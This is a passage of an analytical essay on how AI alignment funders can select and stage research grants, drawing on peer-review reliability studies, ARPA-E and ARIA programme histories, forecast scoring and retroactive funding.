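More reviewers would help. If a single reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has this reliability:

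kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

At the Austrian Science Fund, a single reviewer's reliability was 0.26. Combining three such reviewers would raise reliability to 0.51, and it would take nine to pass 0.75. Few alignment topics have nine people who know the work and have no stake in the decision. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, only three experts rated the importance of the top-ranked research area.

Averaging also can't remove an error that all the reviewers share. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found two possible errors of this kind when they helped to run a grant competition at a US medical school. They gave each of 142 researchers 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150, and hid everyone's identity. One possible error was that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own field. Those closest to a proposal's subject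 scored it about one point lower, on a ten-point scale, than those furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists see more of a proposal's faults. They found no sign that reviewers were trying to hold back rivals.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that a little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of proposals lost points. They measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The novelty finding is less secure than the one about specialists, because nobody can assign novelty at random. The penalty was also small and statistically insignificant until the researchers controlled for other features of the proposals. And they couldn't observe true quality, so the most novel proposals may have been worse.

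An alignment funder could easily repeat the first error by sending interpretability proposals to interpretability researchers and mathematical proposals to general machine learning experts, because it knows no mathematicians in the field. The interpretability proposals could each lose a point just because their reviewers know more about the subject. The funder should either have the same people review both groups or compare proposals only within each group.

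### What ARPA-E's managers did with the scores

ARPA-E asks outside experts to score every full proposal, but lets its program managers ignore the scores. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses this arrangement to compare the managers' choices with those a panel would have made. It draws on 1,216 proposals that ARPA-E received from 2009 to 2015 and interviews with nine current and former staff.

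A typical ARPA-E proposal had three reviewers, who rated its likely impact, its scientific merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan, each from 1 to 5. Goldstein and Kearney combined these ratings into an overall score. Applicants could reply to the reviews. The manager then recommended which proposals to fund, and the agency's director nearly always agreed. ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals.

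The managers gave the scores some weight. An extra point on a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if they had funded the proposals with the highest averages. Average scores and differences between programmes together explained only 13% of the variation in the managers' choices.

To find out how often managers overruled the reviewers, Goldstein and Kearney set a hypothetical cutoff for each programme. For example, ARPA-E funded nine of 74 proposals in a programme on car batteries, so the cutoff was the ninth-highest score. Of the completed projects in the study, 55% had average scores below their programme's cutoff. If the managers had ignored scores, the figure would have been about 69%. Ranking proposals by their lowest score would have excluded 52% of the projects, and ranking them by their highest would have excluded 47%.

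The managers tended to choose proposals that divided the reviewers. A proposal with scores of 4, 3 and 2 has the same average as one with three 3s, but it was roughly 14 percentage points more likely to be selected. The advantage seemed to come from having a champion, meaning at least one reviewer who rated the proposal highly. Once Goldstein and Kearney took account of the highest score, the lowest made no clear difference. Managers also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative". If one of three reviewers used the word, the proposal was about 13 percentage points more likely to be selected than one with the same average score and no such comment.

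The scores leave most of the managers' choices unexplained. Some managers told Goldstein and Kearney that they read the comments and ignored the numbers. Managers could also discount reviewers they knew to be harsh or to be reviewing outside their expertise. Some managers wanted a range of technical approaches so that at least one might reach the programme's target. Most outside reviewers see only a few of the proposals, so they can't easily judge what each one adds to that range. Managers also differed in their personal taste for risk, with some mixing safe and risky projects and others preferring all their projects to be risky.

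### Whether the managers chose well

ARPA-E had completed 165 of these projects, at a cost of $393 million, by the end of 2015. The table compares projects below the average-score cutoff with the rest, allowing for the programme, the type of organisation and the size of the award. "Market engagement" includes private investment, a new company, a commercial product or a further government partnership.

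| Result by early 2016 | Share of all projects | Difference for low-scoring projects, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| At least one paper | 45% | −6, give or take 15 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +3, give or take 23 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3, give or take 17 |
| Any of the three | 75% | +4, give or take 14 |
| All three | 8% | −2, give or take 15 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the margins of error are wide. The low-scoring projects might have been anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to lead to a patent application. Goldstein and Kearney ran 15 such comparisons, using average, lowest and highest scores, and two showed a difference. Projects with an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the three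 results. In 15 comparisons, chance could easily produce one or two differences this strong.

Equal success rates among funded low-scoring and high-scoring projects would not show that managers choose better than panels. Suppose a manager funds 50 high-scoring and 50 low-scoring proposals, and 40% of each group succeed. To fund the low-scoring group, the manager turned down 50 other high-scoring proposals. If 60% of those would have succeeded, following the scores would have produced 50 successes instead of 40. If only 20% would have succeeded, it would have produced 30. ARPA-E has no results from the proposals it rejected, so nobody can tell which case is more accurate.

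The result does count against the view that scores were a good guide and managers overruled them carelessly, because the low-scoring projects should then have done worse. The scores may have contained little information, as at the NIH, or the managers may have found strengths that made up for a low score. The managers may also have rescued some weak choices afterwards, since they steer projects while they run and can stop them.

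The study's measures and timescale also limit it. Papers and patents are outputs, and the private investment it counts as market engagement shows only that somebody expects a profit. The oldest projects started only about six years before the study period ended, while transforming the energy system, as ARPA-E aims to do, will take decades. The managers deliberately took risks, so their choices might include more expensive failures or a few huge successes, neither of which would show up this early. The paper also discloses that Kearney works as an investor with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

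An alignment funder should be wary of copying the indifference of ARPA-E's managers to low scores. If a battery project fails, ARPA-E loses only the grant, so it can reasonably fund an idea that one reviewer loves and another hates. In alignment, the reviewer who hates the idea may have noticed that it would make models more dangerous. A manager should be free to overrule objections that a project won't work, but should have to answer any objection that it would do harm in writing before funding it.

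The choice of who decides matters more when many people can each approve a project on their own. Suppose ten grantmakers see the same harmful proposal, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them funds it is about 65%. If the same ten people sat on a panel that required a majority, they would almost never fund it.

The National Academies committee heard that colleagues at ARPA-E challenge one another's plans vigorously but without ill will, and several former managers said the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. Managers serve three-year terms, so they have little career reason to choose safe projects. Open challenge and short terms would both be useful in alignment, but a manager who will soon need a job at a frontier developer may be reluctant to fund work that embarrasses such a company.

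### How alignment funders choose

UK AISI's Alignment Project combined a panel with some of the help a program manager might give. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a process in two stages. Applicants first sent a short form with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. AISI judged these on five criteria:

- whether the proposal is relevant to the project's research priorities
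- whether the plan is feasible
- whether it is innovative
- whether it is actionable, including how findings would reach the people who could use them
- whether the team is likely to deliver

Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a research sponsor, an expert assigned to help them. A panel that did not include the sponsors made the final assessment, and each organisation contributing money could also score proposals by its own criteria.

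*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The sponsors helped applicants refine their theories of change, plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board examined them.

Most of the selection therefore happened before anyone got this help. About one application in eight passed the first stage, while nearly six in ten shortlisted proposals were funded. The timetable allowed a week between the short-form deadline and the shortlist announcement. If reviewers disagree about full NIH applications, they probably disagree at least as much about a form this short. A team with a good idea but a clumsy account of its route to impact could have been among the roughly 700 that never met a sponsor.

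A sponsor who knows the field can point out that a team's supposed user has no interest in the result, which is more useful than any score. But once applicants have had four weeks of help, the panel can no longer tell from the theory of change how well they understand the route themselves. Keeping the sponsors off the panel at least prevents them from judging proposals they helped improve. AISI could also have kept the theory of change from the first form and shown the panel both versions.

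None of the five criteria covers whether the work would happen anyway or whether it might do harm. AISI does consider the first question for its Challenge Fund, which makes smaller awards for AI security research. According to AISI's *Grants*, it looks for proposals with clear pathways to impact for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding".

The projects are also hard to compare because they differ so much. The 60 include a plan by LawZero, a nonprofit, to build an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect, and work by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on rules and incentives for AI systems. Few people can judge both, so one is likely to get harsher reviewers than the other. The funders include OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, as well as Anthropic and Microsoft. Their involvement brings possible users of the research into the decision early,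 but these companies may prefer research that would not delay their own releases.

UK AISI has run this exercise only once. It had announced that applications would reopen in summer 2026, but it now describes the project as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although it expects to run other academic grants. The projects from the one round are too recent to show whether the process picked good ones.

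Coefficient Giving, where a grantmaker usually needs only one colleague's approval, can decide within two weeks. In 2025, AISI scheduled its decisions for eight to ten weeks after the first deadline.

Rejected applicants can reasonably complain when a funder decides without formal criteria. They can't tell whether they lost because of the science, the route to impact or something a grantmaker heard from a friend, so they can't improve the proposal or contest the decision. Goldstein and Kearney note that even funders that score proposals face complaints about fairness and transparency when they pass over the highest-scoring ones. The complaint is more serious in a small field with one dominant funder, because a team has few other places to seek a large grant if a Coefficient Giving grantmaker misjudges it.

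The case for judgement is that criteria make decisions look more consistent than they are. NIH reviewers still disagreed when they used the agency's published criteria. Funders who use a list of criteria may also add scores that they should multiply. A project that scores 5 for feasibility and 1 for use may get the same total as one that scores 3 for both, although a result that nobody uses is worth nothing. A good grantmaker would reject the first project. They can also call a safety team and ask another question if the team sounds hesitant, which a scoring form doesn't allow.

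But a funder can let grantmakers use their judgement without keeping their reasoning secret. ARPA-E's managers chose freely, and outsiders could still study their choices because the agency had kept every score, comment and decision. A grantmaker could do the same by asking two outside reviewers for short written opinions, making their own decision, and writing a paragraph on why they agreed or disagreed with the reviewers. This would take a few hours per grant. Without such a record, nobody can tell a grantmaker who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 30% of the time, and neither can learn from the other.

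### AI systems as judges

AI systems could do some of this work, and they already predict experimental results better than many experts. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, gave language models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's abstract, one with an altered result. The models picked the real one 81% of the time on average, and the neuroscientists 63%.

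*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on a task closer to alignment, predicting which of two ideas for an AI method would do better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, a model the researchers had trained for the task was right 64% of the time, while human experts were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The model also scored 64% on unpublished ideas, so its accuracy didn't come only from memorized papers. General-purpose models of the time did no better than chance, but today's are far more capable.

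The most recent evidence on choosing experiments comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which gave AI models and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each person or model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

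This is strong evidence that an AI model can help a research team get an answer efficiently, but much weaker evidence that it can judge whether the answer is worth having. In TasteVal, somebody had already chosen the questions, and the researchers could score the answers, whereas a funder has to decide which questions to pay for. In the test of a model's stated reasons, an efficient experimenter could find out within weeks whether the hints work, which would improve the estimate of technical success. But the same skill wouldn't reveal whether a safety team would delay a release because of the result, or whether a rival would release an equally dangerous model that month.

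Training a model to judge impact would also be hard. Wen and colleagues had thousands of pairs of ideas with known results, but alignment has no comparable list of projects with known effects on harm. A model trained on published papers, citations or past grants would learn to predict publication, citations or funding, and a model trained on grantmakers' decisions would learn their mistakes as well as their skill.

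If several funders relied on the same AI model to judge proposals, they would tend to reject the same good projects. Applicants can also use that model to test and rewrite a proposal until it scores well. Funders should hesitate to use a developer's model to judge proposals that aim to find faults in that developer's models.

A funder can still use AI where the answer is checkable. Before a shortlisting meeting, a model could predict the result of each proposed experiment, look for earlier work that answers the question, and write the strongest objection it can to each link in the route. If reviewers have a week to read 800 forms, this would help them spend time on the doubtful cases. The funder should test the model first, for example by giving it the same proposal written in two styles to check that its verdict depends on the project and not the writing.

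### Matching the decider to the project

A panel suits a funding round for dangerous-capability evaluations. Methods in this area are fairly mature, so reviewers can check a test's error rates and reject flawed designs, which panels do best. At least one reviewer should have worked on release decisions, so that the panel can judge whether anyone would use the test. Once the panel has removed the weak proposals, small differences in score mean little, so the funder could draw lots or choose a set that covers different dangers.

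Production monitors suit a program manager because they meet the conditions for the ARPA model. A manager can pick three monitors that are unlikely to miss the same kind of sabotage, while a panel might give its top three scores to versions of the same idea. ARIA, a British research funder that recruits programme directors, already funds AI safety research this way. Its Safeguarded AI programme, described in ARIA's *Funded projects*, pays for teams in formal verification and related mathematics.

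For the study of how training shapes a model's goals, an average score is likely to mislead. Reviewers have no agreed measure of success, so they will probably disagree, and the most original version of the project may score worst. ARPA-E's preference for a champion makes more sense here. The funder could back the study if one qualified reviewer with no ties to the team argues for it in writing and answers the other reviewers' objections.

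A mathematical theory of agents needs two judges. A mathematician can tell whether the problem is open and the approach sound, but may not know whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a trained neural network. An alignment researcher can judge that, but may not be able to follow the proof. Averaging their scores would mix separate questions. The funder should require approval from both, unless it has decided to support pure theory for its own sake.

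An informal grantmaker is most useful when a grant is small or a delay would ruin it. Suppose the team with the invented test wants $30,000 for a pilot before a developer's next release. Nine reviewers spending one day each, at $1,000 a day, would cost $9,000, or 30% of the grant, and might not finish before the release. One grantmaker should decide that week instead. The same nine reviews would cost 1.5% of the full $600,000 grant, which is cheap if they stop the funder from paying for a test that no developer wants.

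## Releasing money in stages and scoring the forecasts

A funder who can't tell whether a $600,000 project will work can pay for a small part first, look at the result and then decide about the rest.

### What a pilot is worth

Suppose the project has a 40% chance of producing a result that the funder values at $1.2 million, and otherwise produces nothing. If the funder pays for everything at the start, it loses $120,000 on average:

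0.4 × $1,200,000 − $600,000 = −$120,000

Now suppose the first $100,000 pays for a pilot that always shows correctly whether the project will succeed. The funder pays the other $500,000 only if the pilot succeeds, and gains $180,000 on average:

0.4 × ($1,200,000 − $500,000) − $100,000 = $180,000

The whole improvement comes from not spending $500,000 in the six cases out of ten where the project would have failed. The project is no more likely to work than before.

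Real pilots make mistakes. Suppose this one is right 80% of the time, whether the project is good or bad. Of 100 such projects, 40 would succeed, and 32 of those pass the pilot. So do 12 of the 60 that would fail. The funder therefore pays for 44 full projects to get 32 successes, and its average gain falls to $64,000:

0.32 × $1,200,000 − 0.44 × $500,000 − $100,000 = $64,000

If the pilot were right less than 69% of the time, the staged grant would lose money too.

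| How the funder pays | Average gain | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | −$120,000 | 50% |
| After a perfect pilot | $180,000 | 14% |
| After a pilot that is right 80% of the time | $64,000 | 30% |

The last column shows that a funder who releases money in stages needs to know less in advance. If one reviewer puts the chance of success at 40% and another at 60%, they disagree about whether to fund the whole project at once, but both should be willing to pay for either pilot. This is valuable because reviewers often disagree, and they can decide to fund a pilot without first settling the argument.

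Staging also has drawbacks. The imperfect pilot rejects eight of the 40 good projects. If the funder were already more than 74% sure of success, those losses would outweigh the savings, and the funder should pay for everything at the start. A pause between stages can also make a team lose staff or miss a release. The pilot is useful only if the funder would stop after a bad result.

### Testing the cheap, doubtful links first

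A project's route to impact has several links, so the funder has to choose which to test first. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, describes a rule he worked out for making this choice in his own projects. He used to start with the easiest step, but often he finished all the easy steps, found that the hard one was impossible, and had to throw the finished work away.

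Starting with the hardest step isn't quite right either, because a step can be hard in the sense of being slow without being likely to fail. Steinhardt recommends starting with whichever step gives the most information per unit of time. In one of his examples, an easy step takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Both must succeed. If a failure shows only at the end of a step, the researcher can compare the time that each order would save:

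- Easy step first: a 10% chance of avoiding 240 minutes of work saves 24 minutes on average.
- Hard step first: a 60% chance of avoiding 30 minutes of work saves 18 minutes on average.

The easy step should therefore go first, although the hard one is six times as likely to fail. If the hard step took only two hours, it should go first instead.

The answer also depends on when a failing step shows that it is failing. Steinhardt's other method assumes that a failure is equally likely to appear at any moment. If a step takes time T and succeeds with probability p, failures appear at this rate:

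λ = ln(1/p) ÷ T

The rate is about 0.0035 per minute for the easy step and 0.0038 for the hard one, so the hard step now goes first. With more than two steps, the researcher sorts them from highest rate to lowest.

A funder can apply the same reasoning to money instead of time. In the invented project to test whether a model's stated reasons leave out what drives its answers, the team gave its method a 40% chance of working and gave a working test a 30% chance of adoption. Suppose a pilot of the method costs $100,000, and the calls and meetings to find out whether a safety team would use a working test cost $5,000. If the funder asks the safety team first and runs the pilot only if the team is interested, the two checks cost $35,000 on average ($5,000 + 0.3 × $100,000). If the funder runs the pilot first and asks the safety team only if the method works, they cost $102,000 on average ($100,000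 + 0.4 × $5,000). The safety team's answer may be wrong, but asking first still makes sense because it costs one-twentieth as much as the pilot.

Steinhardt argues more broadly that a researcher can often learn whether a step is feasible without completing it. He calls this "de-risking" and recommends doing it for every part of a project before carrying out any part in full. For instance, someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some of them before building the full dataset.

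He also suggests measuring a ceiling, which means replacing a difficult component with a version that cheats, to see how well the whole system could work. The invented project's team could do this for the link between its test and a release decision by writing a mock report of what a perfect test might find and asking the people who advise on releases how they would respond. If even this report wouldn't persuade them to delay, the team has no reason to spend two years on an imperfect test. Advisers may be more willing to recommend a delay in an exercise than when a launch is at stake, so a "yes" to delaying is weaker evidence than a "no".

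For theoretical work, Steinhardt recommends looking for counterexamples and running simulations before attempting a proof. The mathematician studying when a goal-pursuing system will resist being switched off could spend the first two months looking for counterexamples to the conjecture in small cases. A funder could fairly make the rest of the grant depend on this search, but not on producing half a proof by a set date.

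A funder should ask why a pilot failed before deciding to stop. Steinhardt warns that a researcher who tries one version of an idea may have tested only 0.1% of the possible versions, so a failure is weak evidence against the idea unless the researcher finds out why it happened. When Redwood's injury filter missed its target, for instance, the result did not show whether the problem was adversarial training itself or how the team had carried it out.

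The evidence that the approach works is mostly Steinhardt's own experience. He made little progress for more than a year before adopting it, then finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes also helped. He admits that his probabilities are made up and that nobody can estimate them well in practice, but the order often doesn't depend on precise figures, as with the $5,000 check and the $100,000 one. A bigger limitation for alignment is that nobody can easily test the last link, from a changed decision to less harm.

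### Milestones at DARPA and ARPA-E

Funders use go/no-go milestones to release money in stages. Each milestone is a result, agreed in advance, that a team must reach by a set date for funding to continue.

DARPA has gone back and forth on using milestones. In the 1960s and 1990s, according to Azoulay and colleagues, it issued broad calls and tried to pick the right people. Under George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether from 2001 to 2008, it emphasised milestones and go/no-go reviews. Tether's DARPA ended projects that missed their milestones. During his tenure, academic researchers' share of the agency's funding fell by half, although its total funding stayed level. Tether was also moving the agency towards military uses, so milestones may not have caused the fall. DARPA has celebrated successes from both kinds of period, and its history can't show which approach worked better.

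ARPA-E kept better records. Its staff and each new team start with the result they hope for and work backwards to set yes-or-no milestones, the first usually early in the second year. Teams tend to propose targets they know they can reach, so the agency pushes for harder ones, which the National Academies committee heard described as "to the edge, but not over". Every quarter, the program manager rates each project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a major one and may not recover.

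Managers changed projects much more often than they ended them. Of 440 projects that the committee's consultants analysed, ARPA-E ended 25 early, or about 6%, and added or deleted a milestone in at least 45%. Budgets and schedules were more likely to grow than to shrink, and the average project gained $0.2 million and half a year. Staging therefore didn't make the agency's research cheaper overall. Any value it had came from moving money towards the projects that deserved it.

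Some evidence suggests that it did. Azoulay and colleagues report that highly rated projects tended to receive more money and that projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that managers responded more strongly to poor performance than to good performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term results such as papers or patents. The managers may have correctly spotted weak projects, or the cuts may have weakened them, since nobody knows what those teams would have done without the cuts. Still, the power to cut failing projects may help explain Goldstein and Kearney's earlier finding that managers could fund proposals that divided reviewers without a clear loss in short-term results.

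The ratings also show why missing a milestone shouldn't automatically end a project. Projects that continued after a red quarter improved to yellow or green in the next quarter 34% of the time. Some had several red quarters in a row and still ran to the end. The committee gives the example of a lead researcher falling ill for a few months, which would be a poor reason to abandon a good idea. But a manager who can always find a reason to continue will rarely stop anything, and a 6% termination rate is low for an agency that deliberately takes risks.

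An alignment funder could easily copy three of ARPA-E's practices. ARPA-E makes proof-of-concept awards of under $1 million, lasting six to 18 months, alongside larger ones. It sets aside the full budget at the start, so teams that meet their milestones don't have to wait for new money. It also writes specific, measurable milestones, which matter because 70% of the projects had at least one change of program manager, so the person who judged a milestone was often not the one who had agreed to it.

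An alignment project would need an earlier check. Checking early in the second year makes sense for a three-year battery project, but the invented test lasts only two years, so it would be halfway over by then. An alignment team can often run a small experiment in weeks, so its first go/no-go date could be three months after the start.

### When early checks discourage exploration

Early checks might also stop people from trying anything new, because a scientist who must show results in three months will choose an experiment that can produce them in that time. The economist Gustavo Manso has argued that short-term rewards and strict termination rules work well for improving a known method, but that exploring new methods requires tolerance for early failure and a long time horizon.

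The best-known evidence for this is a 2011 study by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. They compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity that funds "people, not projects", with similarly qualified scientists funded by the NIH. The charity's scientists could choose and change their research directions, while the NIH's had aims set in advance. Azoulay and colleagues found that the scientists with more freedom published more high-impact papers.

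This is good evidence against managing every researcher by milestones, but weaker evidence that an alignment funder should drop milestones. The charity chooses scientists who have already done outstanding work, and comparing them with similar people can't remove every difference. High-impact papers are also outputs rather than outcomes, and unplanned results are riskier in alignment than in medicine.

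Azoulay and colleagues suggest one way to reconcile the two approaches. At an ARPA-style agency, the program manager explores by choosing the problem and a varied set of projects, so each team can have less freedom. This would suit a program on production monitors, where a manager could fund six methods and drop the three that catch the least sabotage. It would work much less well for studying how training shapes a model's goals, because nobody knows which early results are good signs.

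That study could still have checkpoints, as long as they focused on what the team had learned. For example, the team might have to publish a prediction about two models by the end of the first year and explain any error by the end of the second. A wrong prediction wouldn't end the grant, but failing to make one might. Similarly, when a team misses a target, ARPA-E's staff try to find out what it has learned rather than simply recording the miss, according to the National Academies committee.

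A funder can also guarantee part of a grant and attach conditions to the rest. For example, $52 million (about a third) of a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution is conditional.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, one of the largest public programmes in AI safety, shows what staged funding can do when the world changes faster than the research. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

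The programme originally aimed to build what ARIA called a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical models of the world, and proofs about those models, to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes a plan to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, which would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

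ARIA divided the work into three parts and released the money for two of them in phases.

| Part | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | A language and platform for writing mathematical models and checking proofs | Continued with a wider scope and more money |
| Machine learning | A first phase, then £18 million for one team | Cancelled |
| Applications | First-phase projects, then a second call for uses in physical systems | First-phase projects continued, but ARIA dropped the second call and turned to cybersecurity |

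ARIA changed its plans for the machine learning part of the programme within months. Its *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for the first phase of that part, is dated 2 April 2025. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) listed the second phase that June, with £18 million for a single team. By the end of the year, ARIA had decided to put its effort into tooling instead, and the £18 million, about 31% of the programme's backing, went there. ARIA's page on the programme now describes the machine learning part as cancelled in a "strategic pivot".

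ARIA gives several reasons in *Safeguarded AI*, its page about the programme. Frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected, so it saw more value in building tools that the next general-purpose models could use than in training specialised models to use them. ARIA had also hypothesised that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and it says events proved this wrong. Ammann adds that an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that AI agents can write and mathematically verify.

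None of these reasons is a missed technical milestone. The machine learning team could have met every target and still built something that general-purpose models had overtaken, for a deployment system that governments weren't going to require. ARPA-E's go/no-go reviews mostly check whether a technology works. ARIA's experience suggests that an alignment funder should review the whole route at each stage, including whether the user still wants the result and whether newer models have made it unnecessary.

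Stopping between phases was also much less disruptive than breaking contracts would have been. ARIA let the first-phase application projects run to their scheduled end, said it might extend a few exceptional ones, and left the tooling contracts unchanged. Teams that had hoped to bid for the second call still lost their chance. If a funder changes direction often, good teams will stop preparing for its later phases.

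It is too early to know whether the change was right, and the new goal will make it harder to judge. Ammann expects the most consequential applications to come from other people after the programme ends. An assessor in 2028 could count a useful piece of verified software as a success, although the original plan was to change how the world deploys powerful AI. ARIA has kept the 2024 plan online, so the assessor can score the original and new goals separately. The result of the original route is already fairly clear, because the consensus it needed did not come in time and ARIA stopped pursuing it. A funder that lets teams revise their routes should keep every version so that each can be scored.

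### Writing forecasts that someone can score

A funder can use milestones to decide what to do about one project. To find out whether its judgement is any good, it has to compare what it expected from many projects with what happened. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the first, temporary leader of ARPA-H makes the related argument that people who copy the ARPA model should test predictions about why it succeeds, which requires understanding when and why it fails.

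A forecast needs a probability, a date and a named judge. "Developers will find the test useful" has none of them. A better forecast for the invented project would be "By 31 December 2028, at least one frontier developer will have run the test on a model before its release", with a probability of 30%. The funder would also name someone outside the team to judge whether this happened, and specify what evidence the judge needs. Developers may use a method without telling anyone, so the forecast might count as false unless the judge sees written confirmation. The funder should write a separate forecast for each link, because otherwise they can't tell from a failure which part of the route was wrong.

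The judge can then calculate a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 30% scores 0.09 if no developer runs the test and 0.49 if one does. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

This score rewards honest forecasts. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects to score 0.21 by saying so, and a worse 0.30 by claiming 60%. But an applicant has more to gain from the grant than from a good score, so the grantmaker should make a separate forecast before seeing the applicant's.

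When Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy, its staff often attached probabilities to predictions about their grants, such as whether an organisation would reach a milestone within a year. *How accurate are our predictions?* (2022), by Javier Prieto, reported that they had made about 2,850 predictions, of which 743 had come due and been scored. The predictions were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events staff gave a 70% chance happened roughly 70% of the time. But the average Brier score was 0.217, only a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by always predicting 50%.

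Both findings can be true. If 40% of grants succeed and a grantmaker gives every one a 40% chance, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and score 0.24, but they are useless for choosing between grants. A funder needs forecasts that are high for the grants that succeed and low for those that don't. The Open Philanthropy figures are also limited because people usually scored their own predictions, the scored predictions weren't a random sample, and they covered many subjects besides AI.

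An outsider can also review grants without any recorded forecasts. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, did this in *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?* (2021). The fund pools donations for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, including AI. Sempere reached these verdicts on 23 of its grants, leaving out five because of possible conflicts of interest:

| Verdict | Grants |
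|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 |
| As successful as expected | 5 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 |
| Not successful | 3 |
| Too little information | 6 |

Of the 17 grants with enough information, 11 (65%) did at least as well as expected. If the six grants without enough information were included, the figure would be 48% if they all fell short and 74% if none did. The missing information therefore affects the result more than Sempere's verdict on any borderline case could. His verdicts also depend on his own view of what the fund should have expected, which written probabilities would have replaced.

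### How many grants it takes

Even perfect records take a long time to show who has good judgement. Suppose 10% of one grantmaker's projects succeed and 20% of another's do. If each makes 20 grants, the second still has about a 25% chance of having no more successes than the first.

A standard formula gives the number of grants each would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance:

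n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. With rates of 10% and 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 200 grants per group. UK AISI's Alignment Project funded 60 projects in its first round, so it would need more than six rounds of that size to compare two ways of choosing projects.

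A funder can learn faster by scoring events that are more common than final success. If 30% of one group's projects got a trial with a real user and 60% of another's did, about 40 grants per group would be enough to detect the difference. Several funders could also use the same questions and combine their records. One grant can provide forecasts about the method, the trial and the decision, but these aren't independent, so together they provide less information than forecasts about three different grants.

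A funder that scores only the projects it funded won't learn about the good ones it turned down. It could ask a sample of rejected applicants two years later whether they found other money and what came of the work. Those who found money probably had better proposals than those who didn't, but even a biased sample could reveal a mistake the funder keeps making.

These checks can show whether a funder predicts use well, but they leave its estimates of harm averted untested.

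### Paying after the fact

Because forecasting is so hard, a funder could instead pay for work that has already proved useful, which supporters call retroactive funding. The researchers, or investors who back them, take the risk at the start and receive money later if a judge decides the work had enough impact. A prize is similar, except that the funder announces the goal beforehand.

Rewarding projects after they succeed is attractive because it is easier to see whether a developer used a test than to predict whether the developer will. Investors who expect a reward also have a reason to find promising projects that a grantmaker would miss, and applicants gain nothing from exaggerating their proposals.

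Paying for results has worked where people can count the results. In 2009, the Gates Foundation and five governments launched a $1.5 billion commitment to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received the subsidy only as they delivered doses. A funder of alignment research can count the people who use a project's work but not the disasters it prevented, so it would be paying for outcomes and hoping that they led to impact.

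Paying for outcomes can also change the work. A team that earns a bonus when a developer adopts its test has a reason to build a test that developers like, which may be one that their models pass. A funder could withhold the bonus until an independent group has tried to make the test give wrong results, but this would delay the payment and make it less certain.

Small teams would struggle to fund their work while they wait for the reward. If a $600,000 project has a 10% chance of earning the reward, the reward has to be $6 million for an investor to break even, before allowing for the delay. Few graduate students can find an investor willing to take that risk, and those who can may succeed because of their connections rather than the quality of their ideas.

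The most serious problem with paying for results afterwards is that a project can do harm. Suppose a project has an even chance of producing $1 million of benefit or $2 million of harm. On average it makes the world worse off by $500,000. But if the funder pays $1 million for a good result and charges nothing for a bad one, investors will back the project whenever it costs less than the $500,000 they expect to receive. The funder could refuse to reward projects that were too dangerous to attempt, even if they turned out well. But it would then have to judge what a reasonable person would have expected beforehand, which paying afterwards was supposed to make unnecessary.

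Retroactive funding is therefore safest for small, low-risk work whose use is easy to see, such as a dataset or software that several safety teams already rely on. A $50,000 payment could keep the author working on it, and the funder would only need to ask those teams whether they would miss it.
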